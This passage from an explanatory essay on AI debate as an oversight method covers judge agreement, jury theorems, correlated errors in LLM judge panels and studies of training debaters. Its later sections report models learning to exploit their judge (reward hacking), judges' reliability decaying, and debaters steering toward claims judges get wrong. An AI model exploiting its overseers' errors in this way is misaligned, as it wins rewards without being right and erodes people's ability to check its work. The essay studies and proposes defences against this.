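If judges agree 75% of the time and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.25 / 0.5, or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A kappa of 1 means the judges always agree, 0 means they agree as often as chance would predict, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

Chance agreement is higher when both judges accept nearly every solution, or both reject nearly every one. Suppose two judges each accept 90% of the solutions they see. They would agree on 82% of solutions even if their decisions were unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17, even though 85% is higher than the 75% agreement in the previous example.

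Chance-corrected agreement on real judgments of debates can be low. It was 0.32 among the three people who rated the strength of topics in the Intelligence Squared debates. In one experiment by Carro and colleagues, two language models with opposite assigned beliefs read the same debate and agreed in 33.7% of cases. If agreement by chance would be 50%, kappa is about −0.33.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but, like raw agreement, does not measure accuracy. If two judges both mistake jargon for expertise, their kappa may be high because the same speeches mislead them.

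### What a majority vote does to errors

The mathematical case for panels goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* dates his original theorem to 1785 and notes that it concerned choices between two options. According to *Jury theorems*, a separate analysis, the theorem assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of each other and that each has the same chance of being right, above one half. If both assumptions hold, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

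The 78% figure given earlier for three judges who are each right 70% of the time is the sum of two probabilities. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or 34.3%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The table repeats this calculation for other panels, assuming the judges' errors are independent.

| Accuracy of each judge | Three judges | Five judges | Nine judges |
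|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 62% |
| 45% | 43% | 41% | 38% |

If a shared bias lowers every judge's accuracy from 70% to 45%, the accuracy of a majority vote falls by 36 percentage points with three judges and 52 with nine, compared with 25 for a single judge. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) describes Condorcet's result as resting on a "knife's edge", because the majority's accuracy falls towards zero as the group grows if voters are even slightly worse than chance.

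The detective debates of Liu and colleagues suggest that people can be right less than half the time, in which case taking a majority vote can make the verdict less accurate. When only the dishonest side's speeches had been rewritten, readers named the real culprit about 43% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority of three readers would have been right about 40% of the time, and a majority of nine about 33%. These are rough estimates, since some stories were much harder than others.

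A bias may also affect only some debates. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time in ordinary debates but 30% of the time when the dishonest debater uses a particular trick, which happens in one debate out of five. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of three judges is right 76% of the time, and a majority vote of nine about 80%. Adding more judges doesn't improve accuracy further, because large panels almost always get the ordinary debates right and the ones with the trick wrong.

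If training teaches the dishonest debater to use the trick every time, a single judge is right in 30% of debates, a panel of three in 22% and a panel of nine in 10%. The panel of nine was the most accurate before the debater learned the trick.

This is one reason to be wary of applying Condorcet's theorem to trained debaters. *Jury theorems* concludes that huge groups are fallible in "almost all real applications". The Alignment Forum post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* uses repeated questions only to deal with noise in people's answers, and relies on the design of the debate to protect against systematic errors. Kenton and colleagues took eight votes from one model on each exchange, which for the same reason could smooth out only the model's random errors.

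### Judges who make the same mistakes

Most panels fall somewhere between complete independence and identical judgment. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, give a formula for the variance of a panel's error:

variance = (1/K) × e(1 − e) × [1 + (K − 1)r]

K is the number of judges, and e is the share of verdicts that each judge gets wrong. If a wrong verdict counts as 1 and a right one as 0, e(1 − e) is the variance of a single judge's error. The correlation r is 0 if two judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. Dividing by K accounts for the reduction in variance from averaging, and the bracket shows how much of that reduction is lost because the judges' mistakes are correlated.

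If three judges are each wrong 30% of the time, the variance of their average verdict depends on r, the correlation between any two judges' errors. The variance is 0.07 if r is 0, 0.14 if r is 0.5, and 0.21 if r is 1, which is the same as for one judge. With r at 0.5, the variance never falls below 0.105, however many judges are added. Dividing the number of judges, K, by 1 + (K − 1)r gives the number of independent judges that would produce the same variance. With r at 0.5, three judges are equivalent to one and a half independent ones, and adding more never raises that number above two.

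The formula describes how much the share of mistaken judges varies from case to case, not how often the majority is wrong, so it can make a biased panel look good. If judges are wrong 55% of the time and their errors are independent, the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, even though most of the votes are still wrong.

Laddha and colleagues tested 16 small language models on about 65,000 judgments of whether a solution was correct, then tried all ten possible panels of three drawn from the five most accurate models. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. Three independent judges of similar quality would have been right about 97% of the time. The panel's gain of 0.06 percentage points required three times as many model runs.

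These judges had a reference answer to check against, which made their task easier than judging a debate. Some of the shared mistakes may also have been errors in the automatic marking, which no panel could have fixed. But other research suggests that shared mistakes are widespread. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one statement follows from another. Together, they provided about as much information as two independent votes. The formula above would give the same result if r were about 0.44. Picking models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they make different mistakes.

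### Panels of people

Carro and colleagues tested panels on the technical debates described earlier. They grouped people who had each read the same debate alone into 72 panels of three and counted their answers as votes. They also tried giving more weight to the votes of more confident people.

| Voting rule | Panels right before the debate | Panels right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
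| Weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements were statistically significant, but they show the effect of reading the debate, not the advantage of three judges over one. Counted individually, the 216 people on these panels improved by 13 points. Voting increased this to 19 points because it made the panels worse than individuals when most individuals were wrong and better when most were right.

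The benefit of the panel itself seems smaller. Across the three experiments that supplied these judges, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the panels achieved. This suggests that a panel gains about four percentage points over a single judge, though not everyone in those experiments served on a panel, and 72 panels are too few for a precise estimate.

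The evidence for weighting votes by confidence is also weak. Weighting produced 47 correct panels instead of 45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Confidence was somewhat related to accuracy in this study. In a larger pool of people who had read a debate, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. But the most confident readers of the detective debates were right less than half the time, so confidence may be a useful guide only on some kinds of questions and may mislead on others.

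Voting also did little to overcome a mistaken belief that most of the panel shared. After the debate, panels on which most people had started with a true general belief were right 83.3% of the time. Panels on which most had started with a false one were right 41.7% of the time, up from 19.4% before the debate.

Conferring did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In a separate experiment, 127 people read a debate and then joined a text chat in small groups for three to ten minutes. A coordinator posted neutral prompts to encourage everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0% before the chat and 62.2% after it, because six people changed to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. Average confidence nevertheless rose from 65.8 to 71.1.

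Carro and colleagues also had 105 people each chat with two language models that argued for opposite answers. The participants' accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could easily be due to chance, and they too became more confident.

These results are a good reason not to treat a panel's confidence after a discussion as evidence that it is right. They are weaker evidence about how tournament judges confer. A panel at the World Universities Debating Championships has an experienced chair and fifteen minutes for discussion, and its members have more to remind each other of because they have heard a much longer debate.

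### Panels of language models

Carro and colleagues controlled the make-up of their LLM panels more tightly. They assigned each judge a true or a false general belief and gave one belief a majority of exactly one judge, so a panel of three split two to one and a panel of seven split four to three. The majority held the true belief in half of the panels and the false belief in the rest.

Most panels were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed panels drew on five models, and each judge had a persona with, for example, a particular religion and political affiliation. The table shows accuracy at each stage. For panels that did not have to agree, this is the accuracy of the judges' individual answers.

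| Procedure | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vote, 3 copies | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| Simple vote, 7 copies | 52.5% | 56.3% | |
| Weighted vote, 3 copies | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| Weighted vote, 7 copies | 63.1% | 62.1% | |
| Discussion, 3 copies | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Discussion, 7 copies | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Discussion until consensus, 3 copies | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
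| Discussion, 3 mixed judges | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Discussion, 7 mixed judges | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve final accuracy under any procedure. This is partly because the design made a majority with the false belief equally likely on panels of both sizes. If judges were instead recruited at random from a pool in which 60% held the true belief, those holding it would be the majority on 65% of three-judge panels and 71% of seven-judge panels.

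The panel's make-up mattered far more than its size. When three copies of Claude voted, panels were right 95.5% of the time if most judges had been assigned a true belief and 12.1% of the time if most had been assigned a false one. The average, 53.8%, is far from either group's accuracy. Assigned beliefs may be harder to change than real ones, but the result clearly shows voting preserving a mistake that most of the panel shares.

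Requiring consensus made the panels significantly less accurate. Nearly all the harm was to panels with a true-belief majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Some of this fall comes from the scoring, because Carro and colleagues counted a panel as wrong if it never reached agreement, which happened on about 16 of the 386 panels. Twenty-four panels went from right to wrong during the discussion, so up to two-thirds of them may have deadlocked rather than agreed on the false answer. In a debate tournament, the chair would break such a deadlock with a vote.

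Judges were also under pressure to conform. When the panel had to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, and judges in the majority 5.1%. Without that requirement, the figures were 25.1% and 8.2%.

Discussion did help the mixed panels. It raised the accuracy of seven mixed judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, a statistically significant gain, although half of it only made up for accuracy they had lost while reading the debate. On these panels, minority judges who were wrong switched to the right answer 27.8% of the time, and those who were right gave it up 11.1% of the time. On panels of seven copies, minority judges were more likely to give up a right answer (16.5%) than to correct a wrong one (8.6%).

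The experiment cannot show whether the different models or the different personas caused this improvement. The mixed judges were also more accurate from the start, partly because they adopted their assigned false beliefs less firmly. Carro and colleagues did not test voting with mixed panels, although judges who differ and do not influence each other come closest to meeting Condorcet's premises.

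Discussion worked less well for Laddha and colleagues, who had three models give verdicts and then criticise and revise them for up to five rounds. The best team of different models was 3.3 points less accurate than its strongest member alone. They suggested that a confident mistake can spread because a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the other models little to examine. The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Carro and colleagues compared judges with their own earlier answers, and discussion could improve the average judge but still leave the panel less accurate than its best member.

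### The case for juries

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues for using juries because a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and a jury whose members have different weaknesses might prevent this. Carro and colleagues, who set out to test the idea, describe the argument as theoretical.

The danger is greatest in recursive debates, which narrow a large question to one small claim for the judge to decide, as in the format Barnes and colleagues developed. The dishonest debater has some control over which claim that is. A judge who is right about 99% of claims may still decide every debate wrongly if the debater can always steer towards the remaining 1%. Voudouris and colleagues therefore consider it crucial to know how a jury performs on the worst claims a debater can reach, not just on average.

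Suppose each of three jurors is reliably wrong about 10% of claims. If each juror is wrong about different claims, no claim fools more than one of them and the majority is always right. If all three are wrong about the same claims, the jury is no better than a single juror. If their errors partly overlap, the debater has to find a claim that fools two jurors. This is harder than finding one that fools a single juror, but a debater with enough training may still succeed.

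The six models that screened the detective debates for Liu and colleagues had partly different weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted speeches that misled GPT-5.4. But one speech swayed three of the six models, so a debater could also find weaknesses that several judges shared.

Voudouris and colleagues left four questions open: whether jurors' confidence is accurate enough to weight their verdicts by, how diverse the jurors must be, whether they should talk to each other, and whether people and AI systems should serve on the same jury. They also predicted that larger juries would not reduce a bias the jurors share, as happened with the copies of Claude.

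The results on confidence are less favourable for language models than for people. Among models assigned a false belief, those that answered correctly were less confident than those that answered incorrectly, so weighting their votes by confidence would give the wrong answer more weight. Talking with two AI models on a mixed jury did not improve people's accuracy significantly more than talking with other people.

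The central claim still needs to be tested, because the debaters in these experiments argued for fixed statements and did not look for claims that would fool most of the panel. A suitable experiment would train one set of debaters against a single judge and another against a diverse jury, then compare how often the false answer won. It would have to win less often with the jury throughout training, since the debaters would need time to discover which weaknesses the jury's members shared.

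### Choosing a panel

The easiest choice is to have every judge record a verdict and a confidence rating before seeing anyone else's. This keeps the votes independent and lets the experimenter calculate kappa later. If the judges then confer, the experimenter can compare their verdicts before and after to see whether the discussion helped. No experiment so far supports making judges confer until they agree.

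Designers should pay more attention to a panel's diversity than to its size. Three judges who are each right 75% of the time but make unrelated mistakes are right 84% of the time by majority vote, while three identical copies of an 80% accurate judge are still right only 80% of the time. Designers should therefore compare candidates' mistakes on questions with known answers, rather than assume that different models or nationalities will err differently. It would also be sensible to show candidates the same debates with one side rewritten in jargon, and to avoid filling a panel with judges who all change their verdicts in the same direction.

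Three judges are a reasonable starting point. A larger panel is worth paying for if it makes the majority verdict more accurate on the test questions, which depends on how much of the remaining error is random. Once the judges mostly make the same errors, the money would be better spent on finding a different kind of judge.

The voting rule matters most when accepting a wrong solution and rejecting a correct one are not equally bad. Suppose each of three judges accepts 30% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of correct ones, and their errors are independent. The table compares a simple majority vote with a rule that accepts a solution only if all three judges do.

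| Rule for accepting a solution | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three judges | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three judges | 2.7% | 27.1% |

Requiring judges to be unanimous to accept a solution can help keep training from rewarding wrong answers, but it also lets a critic get a correct solution rejected by misleading just one judge. A simple majority would be safer against critics like those of Wells and colleagues, which learned to condemn everything.

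When the judges disagree, another option is to give the debaters an extra round or send the question to a more expensive judge. This would concentrate effort on the debates that the panel finds difficult, but it would miss a trick that fooled every judge, because the verdict would be unanimous.

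## Training AI debaters against a biased judge

A trick that fools every judge on a panel does limited harm as long as debaters rarely use it. But Irving and colleagues designed AI debate to train models, and training makes a debater repeat whatever it did in the debates it won.

A small bias can therefore have a large effect. Suppose a debater uses a certain phrase in 10% of its speeches, and wins 55% of debates when it does and 50% when it doesn't. Before training, the phrase changes the result of about one debate in 200, which few tests would detect. If each round of training makes speeches with and without the phrase more or less common in proportion to how often they win, the odds of using it grow by a factor of 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, every time:

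odds after n rounds = (1/9) × 1.1ⁿ

The phrase then appears in 22% of speeches after 10 rounds, 55% after 25 and 93% after 50, even though the judge is no more biased than before. Real training is messier than this invented example, but it works on the same principle.

### How tournament style drifted

Tournament debaters have learned from judges' verdicts for decades, but nobody ran an experiment that assigned some leagues to reward fast speech and others to punish it. Other factors, such as easier access to evidence, may explain part of how debating changed.

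*A Theory-Centered Model of Debate Assessment* (Corbit, 2017) describes how American college judges at first used their ballots to criticise fast delivery and jargon, but later accepted both as normal and coached their own students to use them. In the late 1970s, judges began to expect more sources, and debaters sped up to fit them in. Most associations let only coaches and former debaters judge, so people who had succeeded with this style went on to reward it in others.

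Some coaches reacted by forming new associations, including the Cross-Examination Debate Association (CEDA). According to Corbit, debaters in these groups soon adopted the tactics the founders had condemned. In Corbit's case study of CEDA's 2014 championship final, judges' feedback still encouraged speed and jargon, so the new associations had not changed what won rounds.

Corbit was arguing for a new way of judging, and some of the history in the dissertation is doubtful. It lists the National Debate Tournament among the protest groups, but the tournament began in the 1940s, before the trend it was supposedly protesting. In *The 1990s and the Evolution of Debate*, a competitor from 1969 recalls that the tournament's debates in the 1990s had very little in common with those of its first decades. This supports the idea of drift, but it is one person's memory.

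Complaints about delivery are also much older than this account suggests. The 3NR (2020), a debate site, describes a 1918 article in which Chas F. Lindsley, a University of Minnesota professor, made many of the criticisms people still make. A complaint about fast speech is therefore poor evidence of when debaters started to speak faster.

Stock phrases can spread in the same way. In the comments on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, David Africa complained about buzzwords, including "structural reasons", which debaters end up misusing because judges reward it.

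Andy Hume, writing in the Monash Debating Review, called faster, denser speeches "an entirely rational response" to what judges valued. His article also suggests that debaters adapted so quickly because keen ones could learn from many more verdicts than before. The 1994 world champion, Manus Blessing, rarely entered more than four tournaments a year, whereas the British calendar for 2008–09 listed 66.

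One reform that Hume describes did work. When teams began bringing files of prepared cases, organisers largely stopped the practice by wording motions more narrowly, which made the files less useful. Unlike the founders of the new associations, these organisers removed the advantage itself.

### More persuasive debaters in 2024

Early experiments with language models were more encouraging than the history of tournaments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about stories that the judge could not read, as Michael and colleagues had. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write up to 16 versions of an argument and had another model pick the one most likely to convince the judge. This imitates some effects of training without changing the debater.

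Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If one debater's rating is d points higher than its opponent's, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Each debater had one rating for defending true answers and another for defending false ones. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning. The side defending the true answer had the higher rating, and its lead was larger for more persuasive debaters. In the earlier log-odds model, this means that as debaters became more persuasive, the advantage of defending the truth grew faster than the dishonest side's gain from the judge's errors.

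As consultants became more persuasive, by contrast, judges became less accurate, because the consultants improved more at defending false answers than true ones. With the most persuasive models, human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. The figures for LLM judges were 76% and 54%.

The debates relied on software that marked genuine quotations, which would not be possible for many real questions. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot. Earlier training had also made the models tend towards honesty, so they may have been unusually poor liars. Picking the best of 16 attempts is also unlikely to find a trick that the model would use once in a million speeches, whereas training can gradually make such a trick common.

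Arnesen, Rein and Michael did train their debaters, again on questions about stories, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). At each turn, a small Llama 3 model wrote two speeches. The researchers continued the debate from each one and trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. They did not use the correct answers as rewards.

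The fully trained debater beat the version from before this stage 82.5% of the time, and judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training consultants the same way raised their win rate from 36% to about 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate.

Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while trained consultants mostly repeated themselves. To test whether these habits would work on another judge, Arnesen and colleagues showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Its verdicts ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge's did (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51, so the consultants had apparently learned what worked on the original judge in particular.

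The debaters' replies to each other seem to have mattered little. Judges were right 77% of the time with debate and 75% of the time when they read side-by-side speeches from two consultants who had not seen each other's. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from hearing both sides rather than from one side exposing the other's mistakes. The judge's task is harder when it depends on a critic finding a hidden error.

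### Training against a stronger judge

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues came closer to how a company might use debate. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, while the judge stayed the same.

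There were three versions:

- **One turn:** the solver gives a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- **Two turns:** a critic attacks the solution before the judge decides.
- **Three turns:** the solver also replies to the critic.

For comparison, the researchers trained another solver with the correct answers as its reward, which gives a rough ceiling.

In the one-turn version, the solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to exploit the judge, a form of reward hacking. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although nobody had retrained the judge. With a critic, accuracy took longer to peak but then held steady.

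| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, one turn | 72.6% |
| Judge, two turns | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed 45% of the gap between the one-turn version and the ceiling. That percentage is uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single training run. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, the figure would have been 37% or 57%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

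The steadier accuracy matters more than the extra two points. When the correct answers are unknown, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy collapses after the peak is dangerous even if the peak is high.

To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

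TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions the judge accepts, and TN is the number it rejects. A judge that is always right scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

The judge's reliability fell steadily in the one-turn version. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer but eventually fell. When the researchers weakened the judge, its reliability in three-turn debates started lower than the normal judge's in two-turn debates and declined at about the same rate. Even so, the solver's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy with the normal judge. A second speech from the solver can make up for some of a judge's weakness, but it did not stop the decline in reliability.

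Kenton and colleagues also repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. The solver's skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than its skill at mathematics did. The researchers suggest that a judge may have much the same weakness on every problem, whereas mathematical skill depends more on the problem. If so, a few training questions that the judge marks wrongly could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

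The judge could also be too hard to persuade. In a side experiment, the researchers rewarded a critic for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, although a critic trained only to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do it well. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was either too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

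### Does the critic need training?

Training a critic takes a lot of compute, and experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether it helps. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that untrained critics were no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic must learn alongside the solver. Gould and colleagues picked the best of many attempts instead of training, and found that an untrained critic was enough. Picking stronger critiques made no measurable difference to the solver's accuracy.

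The two results may be compatible. Gould and colleagues suggest that picking the best of ten attempts may not be enough for a solver to find something that an ordinary critic would miss, but that training for many steps may be. Their main analysis also covered only 28 questions. On formal mathematical proofs, they found that an extra reply helped the solver win more often but made its solutions less accurate.

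Kenton and colleagues don't need the critic to be honest, because after training they plan to use only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Training a critic this way is reasonable if it leads the solver to produce better solutions. But the critic also learns to attack correct solutions, which is a problem for anyone who later wants to use it to check answers.

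### Training against a weaker judge

Wells and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. They compared two-turn and four-turn debates with two alternatives, a proposer working alone and training on the correct answers.

The proposer's solutions improved in every version. With the weak judge, both kinds of debate did better than the proposer alone but worse than training on the correct answers. With a copy of the debaters' own model as the judge, the versions gave similar results, probably because that judge could already grade the solutions almost perfectly.

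In the four-turn debates, the weak judge began rejecting correct solutions, as described earlier, after the first 50 training steps. The stronger judge developed the same problem, but more slowly and less severely.

The training method probably explains why solutions kept improving while the verdicts got worse. It compared each solution with others to the same problem and rewarded those that did better than the group's average. If a judge used to accept 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and now accepts 30% and 10%, it has become a poor judge. But correct solutions still get a higher reward on average, so the proposer still learns to solve the problem. It would stop improving if the critic became as convincing against correct solutions as against wrong ones.

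Wells and colleagues ran each version only once, and put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the proposer alone. Debate's advantage over the lone proposer may therefore be partly due to better instructions. They estimate a run costs about $250, so repeating the runs would be affordable.

The two training studies seem to disagree about whether debate protects the judge. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had almost mastered its task before training, which they think led Wells's team to limit its reasoning artificially. Kenton's team used harder problems and a more capable judge, but they also limited the length of critiques. They say that exploitation is probably the default outcome without such limits, and Wells's study agrees. Running the same models with and without a length limit, against both judges, would show how much of the difference comes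 from the limit.

### Allowing for some errors

Better judges and limits on critics reduce mistakes but will not eliminate them. In a 2025 post for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Geoffrey Irving proposed a form of debate that would still work if the judge were wrong about a small fraction ε (epsilon) of questions, even if nobody knew which ones.

Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. The debate leads to smaller questions, which the judge answers. Before the debate begins, Bob chooses a rule that picks out at most a fraction ε of the possible questions. If the judge answers one of these, Bob can replace the answer with any other.

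If Alice's claim is false and seems true only because of the judge's mistakes, Bob can find the questions the judge got wrong and correct the answers. If her claim is true, her case has to hold up even when Bob replaces correct answers with false ones. For example, if five separate records each support her claim and any three are enough to prove it, Alice still wins when Bob can overrule the answers about only two. But she loses if her whole case rests on one record, because Bob can overrule the answer about it.

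Irving argued that if both sides have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when such a robust argument exists. He was less sure what would happen with debaters of limited ability.

Bob's rule would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy whether to overrule the judge each time. This borrows the idea behind Barnes and colleagues' cross-examination. Testers could check that the copy stays within its allowance by asking it about a random sample of questions. But the copy would have to work out much of its strategy in advance, which Irving thought could be very hard.

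A more serious difficulty is deciding which questions ε should be a fraction of. Trained debaters may steer towards questions the judge gets wrong, as Voudouris and colleagues warned. If the questions they reach make up less than 1% of those people normally ask, and Bob may overrule the answers to 1% of normal questions, he might be able to overrule nearly every answer that decides a debate. Alice would then lose even when her claims are true. If ε is instead a fraction of the questions that debates reach, the judge may be wrong about far more than 1% of them.

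Designers can see which questions trained debaters reach, but not how many of those the judge gets wrong. A commenter asked how to measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. One suggestion in reply was to give a sample of questions to teams of experts with more time. Another was to raise ε until the method stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. The experts would provide some evidence about the judge's errors. The second approach finds only the largest error allowance at which the method still makes useful progress, which could be well below the judge's real error rate.

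### Checking the judge during training

A designer can watch for exploitation without knowing ε. Wells and colleagues suggested mixing in occasional questions with known answers, which would reveal a judge that was getting worse. A simple audit would work as follows:

1. Set aside questions with known answers that resemble the training questions, and never use them for training.
2. Run debates on them at regular intervals. Record how often the solver wins and how often it is correct.
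3. Record separately how many correct and wrong solutions the judge accepts.
4. Stop when the win rate and accuracy diverge, and return to the last version before they did.
5. Measure that version's accuracy on a second set of questions that played no part in the choice.

In this invented example, each check uses the same 500 questions.

| Training step | Solver wins | Solver is correct | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge's MCC |
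|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 60% | 90% | 30% | 0.62 |
| 100 | 72% | 68% | 90% | 34% | 0.58 |
| 200 | 78% | 72% | 91% | 44% | 0.51 |
| 300 | 84% | 69% | 93% | 64% | 0.37 |

From step 200 to step 300, the solver's win rate rises by six percentage points, but its accuracy falls by three. Someone tracking only the win rate would miss this decline and see steady progress. The designer should stop training and go back to step 200.

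A three-point fall on 500 questions could be chance, but the rise in wrong solutions accepted, from 44% to 64%, is too large for that. An earlier warning was that the judge's MCC fell at every check, even though its accuracy barely changed over the first three, from 82% to 81%. Accuracy held up because the solver was producing more correct solutions, which this judge handles well, even as the judge got worse at rejecting wrong ones.

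The win rate and accuracy can also diverge the other way. In Wells and colleagues' four-turn run with the weak judge, this audit would have stopped training while the solutions were still improving. A designer who needs only the solutions might reasonably continue while their accuracy is rising, but one who needs reliable verdicts should stop.

When two debaters have the same role, their win rate must be measured against a fixed opponent to show whether they have improved. A debater that plays only its current copy will win about half the time, however much both have changed. Kenton and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by matching solvers and critics from different stages of training. The solver seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and the critic about 25%.

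For tasks with few known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful LLM judge's verdicts in place of the correct answers. A judge not used in training can reveal habits that appeal only to the training judge, as GPT-4o did for Arnesen's consultants. The second judge will miss any weakness it shares with the first, which is also the main limitation of juries.

The audit works only on questions that somebody can check, and the debaters may exploit the judge mainly on the others. One warning sign would be a win rate that rises much faster on the unchecked questions than on the checked ones. Another would be judge explanations that keep getting shorter, as they did in the one-turn training. Either sign would be a good reason to pay experts to examine a sample of the unchecked verdicts, though it would not prove that the judge was failing.
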